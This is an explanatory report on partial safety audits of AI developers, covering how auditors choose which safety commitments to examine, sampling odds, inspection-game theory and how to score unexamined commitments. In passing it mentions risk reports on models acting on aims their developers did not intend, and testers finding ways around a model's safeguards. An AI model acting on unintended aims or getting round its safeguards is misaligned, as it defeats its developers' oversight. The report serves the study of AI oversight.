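# Partial safety audits: rating an AI developer's safety commitments when only some are examined

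## What a partial safety audit is and why audits of AI developers are partial

In a partial safety audit, an outside auditor examines only some of an AI developer's safety commitments in a given period. A commitment is a specific thing the developer has said it will do for safety. Some come from voluntary pledges or laws, and many come from the developer's own safety framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A developer can have dozens of commitments across these sources. An audit may end in a rating, which is a published grade, score or verdict on one commitment, on one area such as security, or on the whole company. Customers, investors and officials mostly want to know about the whole company, but a partial audit gives them direct evidence about only part of it.

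At a meeting on 3 December 2026, companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They were acting on a White House accord, which Eastland reported carries no legal weight in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. An Illinois law will require the largest developers to have independent third parties audit their compliance every year from 2028, according to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). Readers of these audit reports will need to know how much of the company each one covers.

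### What developers commit to

Twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and sorts their contents into nine kinds.

| Kind of commitment | What the developer undertakes | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To define levels of ability, such as real help with a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger protection | 9 |
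| Security of model weights | To guard the learned numbers that make up a model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | To keep users from misusing a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | To hold a model back if the safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | To stop building a model on similar grounds | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test hard enough not to underestimate the model | 7 |
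| Timing of evaluations | To test at fixed points, for example before release | 9 |
| Accountability | To set up oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | To revise the framework from time to time | 12 |

These commitments form a procedure. A developer names a dangerous ability, sets the level at which it becomes a concern, and tests its models for that ability at set times. A model that reaches the level must have stronger security and safeguards, and if they are not ready, the developer holds the model back. The accountability commitments specify who makes that decision and who checks it.

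Some commitments are much easier to check than others. In version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. An auditor can check both promises with a few dates and an access list. Anthropic also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, which is harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has more than 65 pages on a single threat, models acting on aims their developer did not intend. An auditor would have to follow that argument and examine the testing behind it before judging whether the effort was significant.

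In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI makes a moderately precise commitment not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An auditor can check whether OpenAI deployed the model and whether the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, made a recommendation first. Whether the remaining risk was small enough is a matter of judgement for OpenAI's leadership, which may approve or reject the panel's advice. A board committee oversees the decision.

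In practice, an auditor often tests a control, which is a concrete procedure or technical measure that carries out a commitment. One commitment can depend on many controls. In its online log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) listed seventeen groups of measures in its plans for a higher standard of security, from patching staff laptops to planting fake model weights as bait for intruders. An auditor who tests three of the seventeen groups can be said to have examined the security commitment, but has covered only part of it.

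Auditors may disagree even about how many commitments a developer has made. Anthropic's numbered item on reports of noncompliance contains at least six separate promises, including anonymous reporting, quarterly updates to the board and protection from retaliation, so it could count as one commitment or as six. In May, OpenAI added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how its practices meet legal requirements. It overlaps in some areas with the older document, so a careless count would include some promises twice. Anthropic also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as less than hard commitments. One goal, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was that by January 2027 the company's own method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons should match everything its paid outside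 testers could find together. Many of the formal commitments are less specific than this. The list also depends on when the auditor draws it up, because Anthropic completed this goal on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October.

### Audits, evaluations and scorecards

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company kept its commitments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit more broadly, as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. They want auditors of AI developers to have deep access to non-public information, such as decision records and interviews with staff.

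A model evaluation measures the model itself. Evaluators might test how much it can help with a cyberattack, or try to get past its safeguards, then report the results. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three uses for outside evaluators: confirming the developer's own tests, checking the same claims by different methods, and supplying skills or capacity that the developer lacks. It treats compliance with regulation as a separate subject.

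Suppose a developer has promised to test how much each model helps with biological weapons before releasing it. An evaluator measures how much help the model gives, while a compliance auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests before release, whether it used the promised method, and whether the results reached the person who approves the release. A developer can therefore pass the audit with a dangerous model if its safety framework is lax enough, or fail with a harmless one because it ran the tests a week late.

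The two kinds of work overlap. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors both verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises the White House accord as calling for an "auditor or evaluator", so the signatories may hire people to do different jobs.

A scorecard is a comparative rating of several companies, based mainly on public evidence and survey answers. Its makers do not need any company's permission, so they can cover every topic and every developer, but they see little of what happens inside the companies.

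### Why an audit covers only part

Sometimes the scope is narrow from the outset. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only its "main procedural commitments" and focuses on procedure, not substantive outcomes. A wider scope costs more. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues gave the following loose cost estimates, with very high uncertainty.

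| Depth of audit | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through its programming interface, with some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate | Several months | One or more systems in more detail, internal documents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| High and very high | Continuous, over years | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |

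The whole company is in scope only in the last row. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, they judged audits of that depth very difficult at best and infeasible at the top level. The million-dollar audit still relies on sampling, and they say it cannot detect problems in unsampled systems and processes. By their account, any audit that a developer could readily buy at the start of 2026 was partial.

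Time and staff probably limit coverage at the largest companies more than the fee does. Illinois's annual audits will apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $1 million fee would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating all of a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, so assessors more often repeat only those results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. It also notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, made a stronger claim in September 2026. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports his view that an audit team must match the development team role for role, and that it cannot audit a role it lacks. If he is right,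 the audit team's staffing determines the scope before anyone considers which commitments matter most.

Confidentiality can also keep an audit partial. A developer has good reasons to keep model weights and security details from outsiders, and Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law and export controls can also restrict who sees what. They propose workarounds from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on devices that it monitors, but these reduce the problem without removing it. Access to documents alone may not help much either. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. A restriction that keeps the auditor from getting necessary evidence is a scope limitation, whether the company or circumstances imposed it. An auditor who freely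 chooses to look elsewhere leaves the same gap in the report, but readers should interpret the two cases quite differently.

Vague commitments are hard to audit even with full access. In WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objects that the Illinois audits would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations". This objection has little force against commitments with a set date, but more against those that depend on a threshold, which developers also struggle to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

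An auditor can handle a vague commitment by checking only the part that leaves a record, such as a signed determination. This risks skewing audits towards whatever is easy to check. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late, a clear breach that it judged to pose minimal risk. It also found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic considered that risk low as well, but a lapse of this kind could hide a dangerous ability, and an auditor would need to know how to run such tests to notice the lapse.

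Other commitments have no record of performance yet because the conditions that trigger them have not occurred. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, even if the company does not plan to release it. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong case for safety if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Until then, an auditor can examine only preparations, such as whether anyone has the authority to order the delay. A company may also change a commitment before the triggering condition occurs. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.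 The February 2026 rewrite makes the company's promises to delay depend on what competitors do.

A dormant commitment can also be triggered. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times story cited in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that at the end of that month the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and that its chief executive described the step as proactive and not a response to any incident. Before counting the delay as evidence that Anthropic had kept a commitment to halt, an auditor would need to find out whether a written condition had required it or the company had just chosen it.

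### A developer with 40 commitments

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A developer has 40 safety commitments, and this year its auditor examines 10. An auditor examined another 20 in an earlier year, and nobody has ever examined the remaining 10.

Coverage is the share of commitments that the auditor examines in the current period. By number, it is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Coverage can also be measured by weight. If each of this year's 10 counts three times as much as each of the others, they carry 30 out of 60 points, and coverage is 50%. The developer might prefer to advertise that auditors have examined 30 of its 40 commitments over time, or 75%. All three figures are correct, and a report that gives one without defining it will mislead some readers.

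The auditor, or whoever publishes the rating, now has four decisions to make.

1. What to examine. There are 10 places and 40 candidates. If the company steers the choice, or the auditor takes whatever is quickest to check, good results on the 10 are weak evidence about the other 30.
2. How to score the rest. The publisher could leave the 30 out, count them as failures, or assume that they resemble the 10. For 20 of them it could also use a carried-forward rating, one from an earlier period that it counts again without a new examination. The same evidence can produce very different totals.
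3. What to say about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined and wrong about the company's overall risk. Their examples include a developer with a well-defended public product and poorly defended model weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the product's safeguards.
4. How long a finding lasts. At 10 commitments a year, one pass through the list takes four years. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Somebody has to decide which revisions, new models or reorganisations amount to a material change, one large enough to put an earlier finding in doubt.

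## Choosing which commitments to examine

Before an auditor can choose 10 commitments out of 40, it has to know what examining each one would involve, which is hard to tell for the vaguer ones.

### Turning a commitment into a test

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches. The auditor can grade a commitment as written, break it into controls and test those, or rate the maturity of the process behind it.

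Suppose the developer in the running example has promised to forecast when its models will reach capability thresholds. It released four models this year. A named employee used a documented method to write a forecast after three of the releases, but skipped the fourth because the team was busy. A colleague reviewed each forecast and sent it to the executives who plan safeguards. They sometimes took it into account.

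An auditor grading the commitment as written might use a pass/fail scale, or degrees such as "compliant" and "partially compliant". Grading this way takes little work, and readers can compare the grade with the published commitment. The developer does forecast, so a generous auditor would pass it, but a stricter one could fail it on the same evidence, and neither would be clearly wrong.

To use controls, the company or a firm it hires first states the required outcome, then lists the measures meant to achieve it. Here there might be five: a named owner, a written method, a new forecast after every release, a second reader, and delivery to the executives. The developer has four of them but skipped the forecast after one release. Homewood and colleagues would have the assessor test a random set of controls for each objective, which adds a second layer of sampling. An auditor who tests two of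 the five at random has a 60% chance of picking two that work and missing the skipped forecast.

The maturity approach uses a scale, typically with five levels, and Homewood and colleagues describe the levels for a forecasting commitment. At level 2, the company has described its process, repeats it on a cycle and gives the results some weight in management decisions. At level 3, it carries out the process consistently, considers emergent capabilities and fully integrates the forecasts into decisions about preparedness. Level 5 requires forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters. The usual target is level 3, so this developer fails because it is at level 2.

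The three approaches have given the same conduct a pass, four marks out of five and a fail, so an auditor should choose the approach before seeing the evidence and name it in the published rating. Homewood and colleagues favour controls for the more ambitious reviews. They think maturity scales probably go beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels when compliance needs only one. Controls also seem the best of the three for a partial audit. But a company that writes its own controls can write easy ones, so the auditor also has to ask whether a company that passed all five would have kept the promise.

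### What a random selection can detect

An auditor who picks commitments at random can calculate how likely the sample is to miss every breach. Suppose the developer has breached 6 of its 40 commitments and the auditor examines 10. There are 3,838,380 ways to choose six commitments from all 40, and 593,775 ways to choose six from the 30 that the auditor does not examine. The chance of missing every breach is therefore 593,775 / 3,838,380, or about 15%. The auditor has about an 85% chance of finding at least one breach, but on average finds only 1.5 of the six.

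The same calculation works for other numbers of breaches.

| Breaches among the 40 | Chance that a random 10 misses all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 6 | 15% |
| 9 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 3.5% |

The table also shows how much an auditor can conclude from a clean result. If the developer had breached 10 commitments, a random sample of 10 would come up clean only 3.5% of the time, so an auditor working at the usual 95% level can rule out 10 breaches but not nine. A clean random sample of a quarter of the commitments is therefore consistent with breaches of nearly a quarter of them, though it doesn't show that so many breaches are likely. If the auditor finds two breaches in the sample, the natural estimate is eight in all, but the auditor can't rule out as many as 18 at the same level.

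Examining a larger random sample helps a great deal in detecting widespread failure but does little to catch a single lapse. The auditor needs to examine 15 of the 40 commitments to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of six breaches, and 38 to have the same chance of catching a lone breach. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find one particular breach that would be catastrophic, such as a failure to protect the model weights.

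All these figures assume that the auditor recognises every breach it examines, and the forecasting example shows how optimistic that is. Suppose that each of the six breached commitments has five controls, one of which has failed, and that the auditor tests two controls per commitment. The chance of finding nothing wrong then rises from 15% to 52%. Reported coverage would be 25% whether the auditor tested two controls per commitment or all five. An auditor short of time may do better to examine fewer commitments thoroughly.

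Random selection also needs a complete list of commitments. If the developer supplies the list, it can leave out an awkward promise made in a blog post, so the auditor should compile the list itself. The way the auditor divides up commitments also affects the selection, since an item split into six promises has six chances of being selected instead of one.

### Selecting by risk, rotation, incident or the company's choice

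A random draw is as likely to pick a publication deadline as the security of model weights. An auditor selecting by risk looks first at commitments whose breach would do the most harm, or where it has some reason to expect trouble, such as a recent change of staff. Selecting by risk can find far more breaches. If each of three risk-based picks has an independent 40% chance of turning up a breach, the auditor has a 78% chance of finding at least one, compared with 39% for three random picks when 6 of the 40 commitments are in breach. The 40% is made up for illustration, and the actual advantage depends on how accurate the auditor's suspicions are.

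The drawback is that the results can't be extrapolated to all the commitments. If 4 of the 10 riskiest are in breach, it would be a mistake to infer 16 breaches among the 40, because the auditor chose commitments that were likely to be breached. A clean result on the riskiest 10 is encouraging about the other 30, but only as far as the reader trusts the ranking, and no formula can determine how far that should be.

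Rotation guarantees that the auditor examines all 40 commitments within four years, whereas four separate random draws of 10 would leave about 13 unexamined. But if the order is published, the developer knows that a commitment examined this spring won't be examined again for nearly four years. Shuffling the order makes the first year's 10 a random sample, but by the fourth year anyone can work out which 10 remain.

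Auditors can use complaints and incidents to choose commitments where someone has already seen a problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest reviews triggered by major incidents or planned releases, and note that long gaps between triggers could let other problems grow unnoticed. This method is a weak basis for inferring whether the developer keeps its other commitments, because it selects breaches that people notice and are willing to report. Homewood and colleagues also list reasons employees may keep quiet, including fear of retaliation and the belief that speaking up will change nothing. A commitment may therefore draw no complaints because the developer is keeping it or because people are afraid to report a breach.

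If the company chooses which 10 of its 40 commitments are examined, a clean result is almost no evidence about the other 30. A company that knows which six commitments it has breached can offer the auditor 10 of the remaining 34, and the audit will come up clean every time. It would also come up clean if the company had breached all 30 of the commitments it held back. A company can get some of this effect without picking the commitments itself. Homewood and colleagues point out that a company free to schedule its own reviews might hold them only when compliance looks good, and they allow for companies exempting evidence they consider too sensitive or costly to provide.

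The company's staff probably know better than any outsider where the weak points are, so an auditor could reasonably ask them which commitments worry them most. The auditor should treat the answers as leads, but decide for itself which commitments to examine, based on risk.

### The square-root rule in certification

Certifiers of management systems, the procedures by which an organisation controls matters such as quality or environmental impact, often audit companies with one system and many sites, such as a bank with hundreds of branches. The International Accreditation Forum's *IAF Mandatory Document for the Audit and Certification of a Management System* (2023) sets the minimum number of sites to visit at the square root of the total, rounded up. For yearly surveillance audits, the certifier multiplies the square root by 0.6 before rounding up. At recertification, it may multiply by 0.8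 if the system has proved effective. For a company with 40 sites, the minimum is 7 visits at first, 4 in a surveillance year and 7 at recertification, or 6 if the system has proved effective.

The certifier must choose at least a quarter of the sample at random. It chooses the rest so that the sites selected over the life of the certificate differ as much as possible, taking account of complaints, earlier findings and changes since the last audit. It also has to audit the central office at least once a year.

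The square-root rule is easy to apply, but it gives less assurance when there are few sites. Suppose that 15% of sites are faulty and, to be generous, that the certifier draws its whole sample at random. With 40 sites, the rule gives a sample of 7, which has a 29% chance of missing all six faulty ones. With 1,700 sites, it gives a sample of 42, which has about a 0.1% chance of missing every faulty one. An AI developer's list of commitments is short, so the rule gives relatively little assurance there.

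A bigger obstacle to borrowing this method is that the International Accreditation Forum permits it only where sites carry out very similar activities, because only then can the certifier learn much about one site by visiting another. Otherwise the certifier has to visit every site at the first audit and at each recertification, and 30% of them in each year between. Safety commitments are mostly unlike one another. For example, a developer that publishes its reports on time may have terrible security. Under a strict reading of the Forum's document, the auditor would therefore have to examine all 40 commitments in the first year and 12 in each year between full audits.

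The square-root rule is better suited to sampling within a single commitment. If a developer has promised to run the same tests before every release and has made 40 releases, the auditor can sample the releases much as a certifier samples branches. The certifiers' rules for handling faults are also worth copying. A certifier that finds a fault must have the organisation investigate whether other sites share it, and must take larger or more frequent samples until it is satisfied that the organisation has regained control. A major fault at any site blocks the certificate for all of them, and the organisation may not avoid this by dropping that site from the scope.

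### When the company knows what the auditor will examine

The analysis so far assumes that breaches are fixed before the auditor arrives, but a company that knows which commitments will be examined can change its behaviour in response. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker with several tasks, whose burden depends on the total attention the tasks take. Rewarding one task more strongly draws attention away from the others. Their example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills on the exam.

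A safety team with a fixed number of hours may spend them tidying the records for the 10 commitments chosen for an audit, and the other 30 may get worse. The rating would then go up while the company as a whole became less safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding any one activity weakens as the activities competing with it become harder to measure, and that it can be best to offer no performance reward at all. This is a reason not to attach large consequences to easy checks, such as publication dates, when the same people are responsible for finding out whether a model is dangerous. Their results on job design suggest that giving the easily measured work and the hard-to-measure work to different people would partly solve the problem. A rich developer could also hire more staff, so the effect should be strongest where skilled safety researchers are scarce.

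The obvious response is to keep the selection secret. Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s, when they worked on checking compliance with arms control treaties (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). If the inspector's plan is predictable, the inspected party breaks the rules wherever the inspector will not be, but if that party always obeys, the inspector would rather not visit. Neither side can settle on a fixed plan, so both randomise.

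*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) derives how likely an inspector with a limited number of visits should be to use one in each period. In one example, the inspector has one visit to use over four quarters, the company plans a single breach, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from getting away with it. The inspector should visit in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. This reduces the company's expected gain to 0.6 of the gain from a successful breach. If the inspector always came in March, the company could get the full gain by committing the breach in any other quarter.

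An inspector can publish these odds in advance, as long as it keeps the actual date secret. Von Stengel shows that a company facing an inspector committed to such a schedule obeys the rules for as long as visits remain. After the last visit, the company no longer has an inspection to deter it. In the four-quarter example, there is a 60% chance that the visit takes place before the last quarter, which leaves the company free of inspection for the rest of the year. An auditor should therefore avoid letting a developer know that the year's examination is over.

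Secrecy can backfire when penalties are weak. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, imagines police who can patrol only some of the roads. Drivers who do not know where the police are will speed everywhere if the fine, multiplied by the chance of meeting a patrol, is less than the benefit of speeding. The police would then do better to announce their locations, because drivers would at least slow down there.

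With 10 commitments examined out of 40, secret selection deters a breach only if the penalty is more than four times what the developer gains from it. Suppose the penalty is three times the gain. A developer that weighed only the gain against the expected penalty would breach all 40 commitments if the selection were secret, but only 30 if the auditor announced the 10. Lazear also considers intermediate policies, in which the police name a stretch of road and patrol part of it. The California Highway Patrol did something like this on the July 4 weekend in 2004, when it announced it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one interstate. The auditor could likewise name 25 commitments and secretly draw its 10 from those. Each of the 25 would then have a 40% chance of being examined, and the expected penalty for breaching it would be 1.2 times the gain, which is enough to deter a breach.

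In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that random crackdowns, in which police concentrate their efforts in intermittent bursts, can be part of the best strategy for a variety of police objectives. They find support for this in Belgian traffic data. An auditor could do something similar by picking one area, such as security, at random each year and examining it heavily.

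Real developers keep some commitments because their staff believe in them, without calculating whether it benefits the company. But the size of the penalty still matters a lot in AI audits. If a developer volunteers for an audit and the report stays confidential, a bad result could carry almost no penalty, and no method of choosing commitments at random will make up for that.

Unlike traffic police, auditors can check past conduct, because many commitments leave dated records such as test results, approvals and access logs. The auditor can announce at the start of the year that all 40 commitments are eligible, and draw the 10 only after the year has ended. By then, the developer can't shift its effort towards those 10 without forging records. Surprise during the year matters most for conduct that leaves little trace. Homewood and colleagues warn that regular reviews may produce "review-time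 behavior", where employees change their habits while the reviewers are around. They add that this could be an advantage if a review is tied to a model release, because employees would be on their best behaviour when the risk is highest.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The best evidence comparing random with targeted selection comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the extra visits at random, while the regulator kept choosing its usual ones, and compared the plants' pollution with that of a control group.

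Doubling the inspections improved compliance only slightly. According to the team's summary in Microeconomic Insights, *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, plants that would have been just above the legal limit moved to just below it, but there was no large reduction across all plants. The extra visits found many more plants polluting above the limit or twice the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit, because the regulator was already visiting the worst offenders. Because the regulator punished only extreme cases, an average plant had little to fear even from daily inspections.

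Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that targets plants using an imperfect signal of how much they pollute, and estimated it with data from the experiment. They did this to separate the effect of extra inspections from the effect of choosing them at random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to pollute most might get ten inspections. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

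This is good evidence for targeting, with some limits. The factor of three comes from the model, because no group of plants in the experiment received extra targeted visits. It also depends on the penalties. Random visits to moderate polluters achieved little partly because those plants weren't penalized, and the visits might have achieved more if the regulator had fined every breach. The regulator also had a history of visits to draw on, although the economists judged its information to be poor. Microeconomic Insights describes a year's pollution being estimated from a couple of half-hour spot checks.

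An auditor examining an AI developer for the first time has no past readings to draw on, and the developer's worst problems may be ones that nobody has thought to look for. The Gujarat study also measured how much pollution fell, not how accurately the inspections described the average plant. It supports letting the auditor choose which commitments to examine when the purpose is to find and fix dangerous failures. But few methods are better than a random sample for telling the public what share of its commitments a developer keeps.

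### Combining a fixed core, risk-based picks and a random draw

Most readers of an audit want both, so the auditor should probably divide its 10 places. A few should go to a fixed core of commitments that it examines every year and announces in advance. These should be the commitments whose failure would be worst, or on which the others depend, such as the security of model weights and the procedure for approving a release. The certifiers visit the central office every year for similar reasons. Announcing the core does little harm, because the auditor wants the developer to concentrate on these commitments anyway. In the published version of his paper, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), Lazear similarly argues for concentrating incentives on people for whom the right action is burdensome.

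The auditor chooses some of the remaining commitments to examine based on risk, using incidents, complaints, recent changes and staff concerns. After the year has ended, it chooses the rest at random from those not yet selected. Only the randomly chosen commitments support an estimate about the unexamined ones, and the estimate quickly becomes less reliable as fewer are chosen at random.

| Core | Risk-based | Random | Commitments in the random draw | Breaches among them that a clean draw cannot rule out (95% level) |
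|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 38 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 35 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 33 | 20 |

The last row meets the certifiers' minimum of a quarter chosen at random, but the developer could still have breached 20 of the 33 commitments in the draw. Three random picks may encourage a developer to be careful, but they provide very little evidence about the full set of commitments. For a first audit, when the auditor has little to base its suspicions on, something like the third row looks more sensible, with two core commitments, three chosen by risk and five at random. The report should give the three sets of results separately, because a single pass rate would mix commitments picked at random with those picked because the auditor expected trouble.

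The split between risk-based and random picks can change as evidence accumulates. If the risk-based picks are in breach much more often than the random ones, the auditor's judgement is good and it should choose more of the commitments by risk. If the two rates are about the same, the auditor might as well choose at random. With three picks of one kind and five of the other, it will take several years of audits to tell whether the rates differ.

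## Scoring the commitments that were not examined

Suppose the auditor in the running example has examined 10 of the 40 commitments and found that the developer met 8. Whoever publishes the rating must still decide how to treat the other 30. Depending on which of six common options they choose, the same evidence can produce an overall score from 20% to 87%.

| Treatment of the 30 | Overall score | Assumption about the 30 |
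|---|---|---|
| Leave them out and re-weight the rest | 80% | The developer keeps them at the same rate as the 10 |
| Score them as zero | 20% | It keeps none of them |
| Give them the average of the examined ones | 80% | It keeps them at the same rate as the 10 |
| Reuse the last score where there is one, and leave out the rest | 87% | Nothing has changed since the earlier audits, and the never-examined 10 resemble the others |
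| Show a range | 20% to 95% | None |
| Give no overall score | None | None |

### What each option rewards

A publisher that leaves out the 30 unexamined commitments divides 8 by 10 and gets 80%. This is the same score it would get by assuming that the developer keeps 24 of the 30, since (8 + 24) / 40 is also 80%, even though the publisher has not made up any scores. The assumption is reasonable if the auditor drew the 10 at random and doubtful otherwise. Leaving out unexamined commitments also rewards a developer for hiding its failures, since this developer would score 8 out of 8 if it could keep the auditor from examining the two commitments it failed.

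A publisher that scores unexamined commitments using an average has to choose which average. Suppose 30 of the 40 commitments concern security and 10 concern paperwork, and the auditor examined five of each. The developer met all five paperwork commitments but only three of the five on security. If the publisher scores the unexamined commitments in each area at that area's average, the total is 8 + 5 + 15 = 28 out of 40, or 70%. This is better than using the simple average of 80%, because the auditor examined a larger share of the paperwork commitments than of the security ones. The publisher could also use the average of other developers. If they keep 90% of such commitments, this developer gets credit for 27 of its 30 unexamined commitments and scores 88%. Any developer that expects to do worse than its peers would then gain by avoiding examination.

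Scoring unexamined commitments as zero removes a developer's reason to hide a commitment from the auditor, because hiding it lowers the score as much as failing it. But it is harsh when the developer didn't cause the gap. If the auditor could examine only 10 of 40 commitments a year, a developer that kept every promise would score 25%, so the score would mostly measure the auditor's budget. Zeros also penalise developers for making more commitments, and the easiest way to raise a score would be to delete some from the framework. A rival with only 10 commitments, all examined and 8 of them met, would score 80% on the same amount of evidence.

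Reusing old scores adds the 20 commitments that an auditor examined in an earlier year. If the developer met 18 of them, the combined total with this year's results is 26 out of 30, or 87%. This method assumes that nothing has changed since the earlier examination, which is less likely to hold as the scores age. The old scores that remain will also tend to be too generous, because a developer will ask for a new examination once it has fixed the problem behind a bad score but has no reason to have a good score re-examined.

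The publisher can print the 10 results without an overall score. Readers who need one number will probably divide 8 by 10 themselves. This option also lets a developer that expects a bad total avoid it by keeping coverage low.

### The range that the evidence allows

The economist Charles Manski has worked for decades on what can be learned from data with missing values. He first works out what the data imply with no assumptions about the missing part, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range of possible answers.

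In the running example, the auditor examined 25% of the commitments and the developer met 80% of those. Let *u* be the unknown share that it met among the other 75%. The overall share is then

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × *u* = 0.20 + 0.75*u*

Since *u* must be between 0 and 1, the overall share is between 20% and 95%. The range is 75 percentage points wide because 75% of the commitments are unexamined. Better results on the 10 examined commitments would move the range up without narrowing it. The range holds however the 10 were chosen, even if the developer picked them, provided the auditor judged each one correctly.

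If the auditor drew the 10 at random, the 95% interval for the share of commitments kept is 50% to 95%. The lower end is calculated as in the previous section. If 21 of the 40 commitments were breached, a random 10 would contain two or fewer breaches only 2.1% of the time, so the auditor can rule out 21 breaches but not 20. The earlier limit of 18 was lower because it came from a one-sided test, which guards against error in only one direction. The upper end is 95% because the auditor has already found two breaches, so at most 38 of the 40 were kept. Drawing at random therefore narrows the range by 30 points with almost no extra work.

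If the publisher also trusts the 20 earlier ratings, it counts 26 commitments as met, 4 as failed and 10 as unknown, which narrows the range further, to 65–90%. This range depends heavily on those ratings still being accurate. If three of the 18 old passes might have lapsed, the lower end drops to 57.5%. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

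A wide range can still be enough for some decisions. Suppose a customer will buy only from developers that keep at least half of their commitments. A second developer also has 40 commitments, of which an auditor has examined 30 and found 24 met. Its range is 60% to 85%, so it qualifies without any assumptions about the other 10. The first developer's range is 20% to 95%, so it may or may not qualify. The customer can't tell which of the two is better, but may only need one that qualifies.

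Ranges still leave some incentive to hide failures. If the first developer concealed its two failures, its range would become 20% to 100%, which looks slightly better. Only readers who go by the lower end would be unaffected, and they are in effect scoring every unexamined commitment as zero. Other readers may take the midpoint, which is 57.5% for the developer's original range. This assumes that the developer keeps exactly half of the unexamined commitments, which nobody has given a reason to believe.

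### A court case about missing hospital data

The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit organisation, grades hospitals on safety from A to F twice a year. A trial order attached to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026) describes how the group has, over time, used most of the six options on the same missing data.

Leapfrog calculates each hospital's grade from 22 measures, 12 of which come from a voluntary survey. When a hospital skips the survey, Leapfrog can use federal data for five of the 12, which leaves seven measures without data. It left out three of these and re-weighted the rest. For the other four, which covered computerised drug orders, bar codes on medicines, intensive-care staffing and hand hygiene, it filled in a score. Under its 2023 method, it reused the hospital's last score if that was recent enough. Otherwise, it gave the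 hospital the average score of similar hospitals on three of the four measures.

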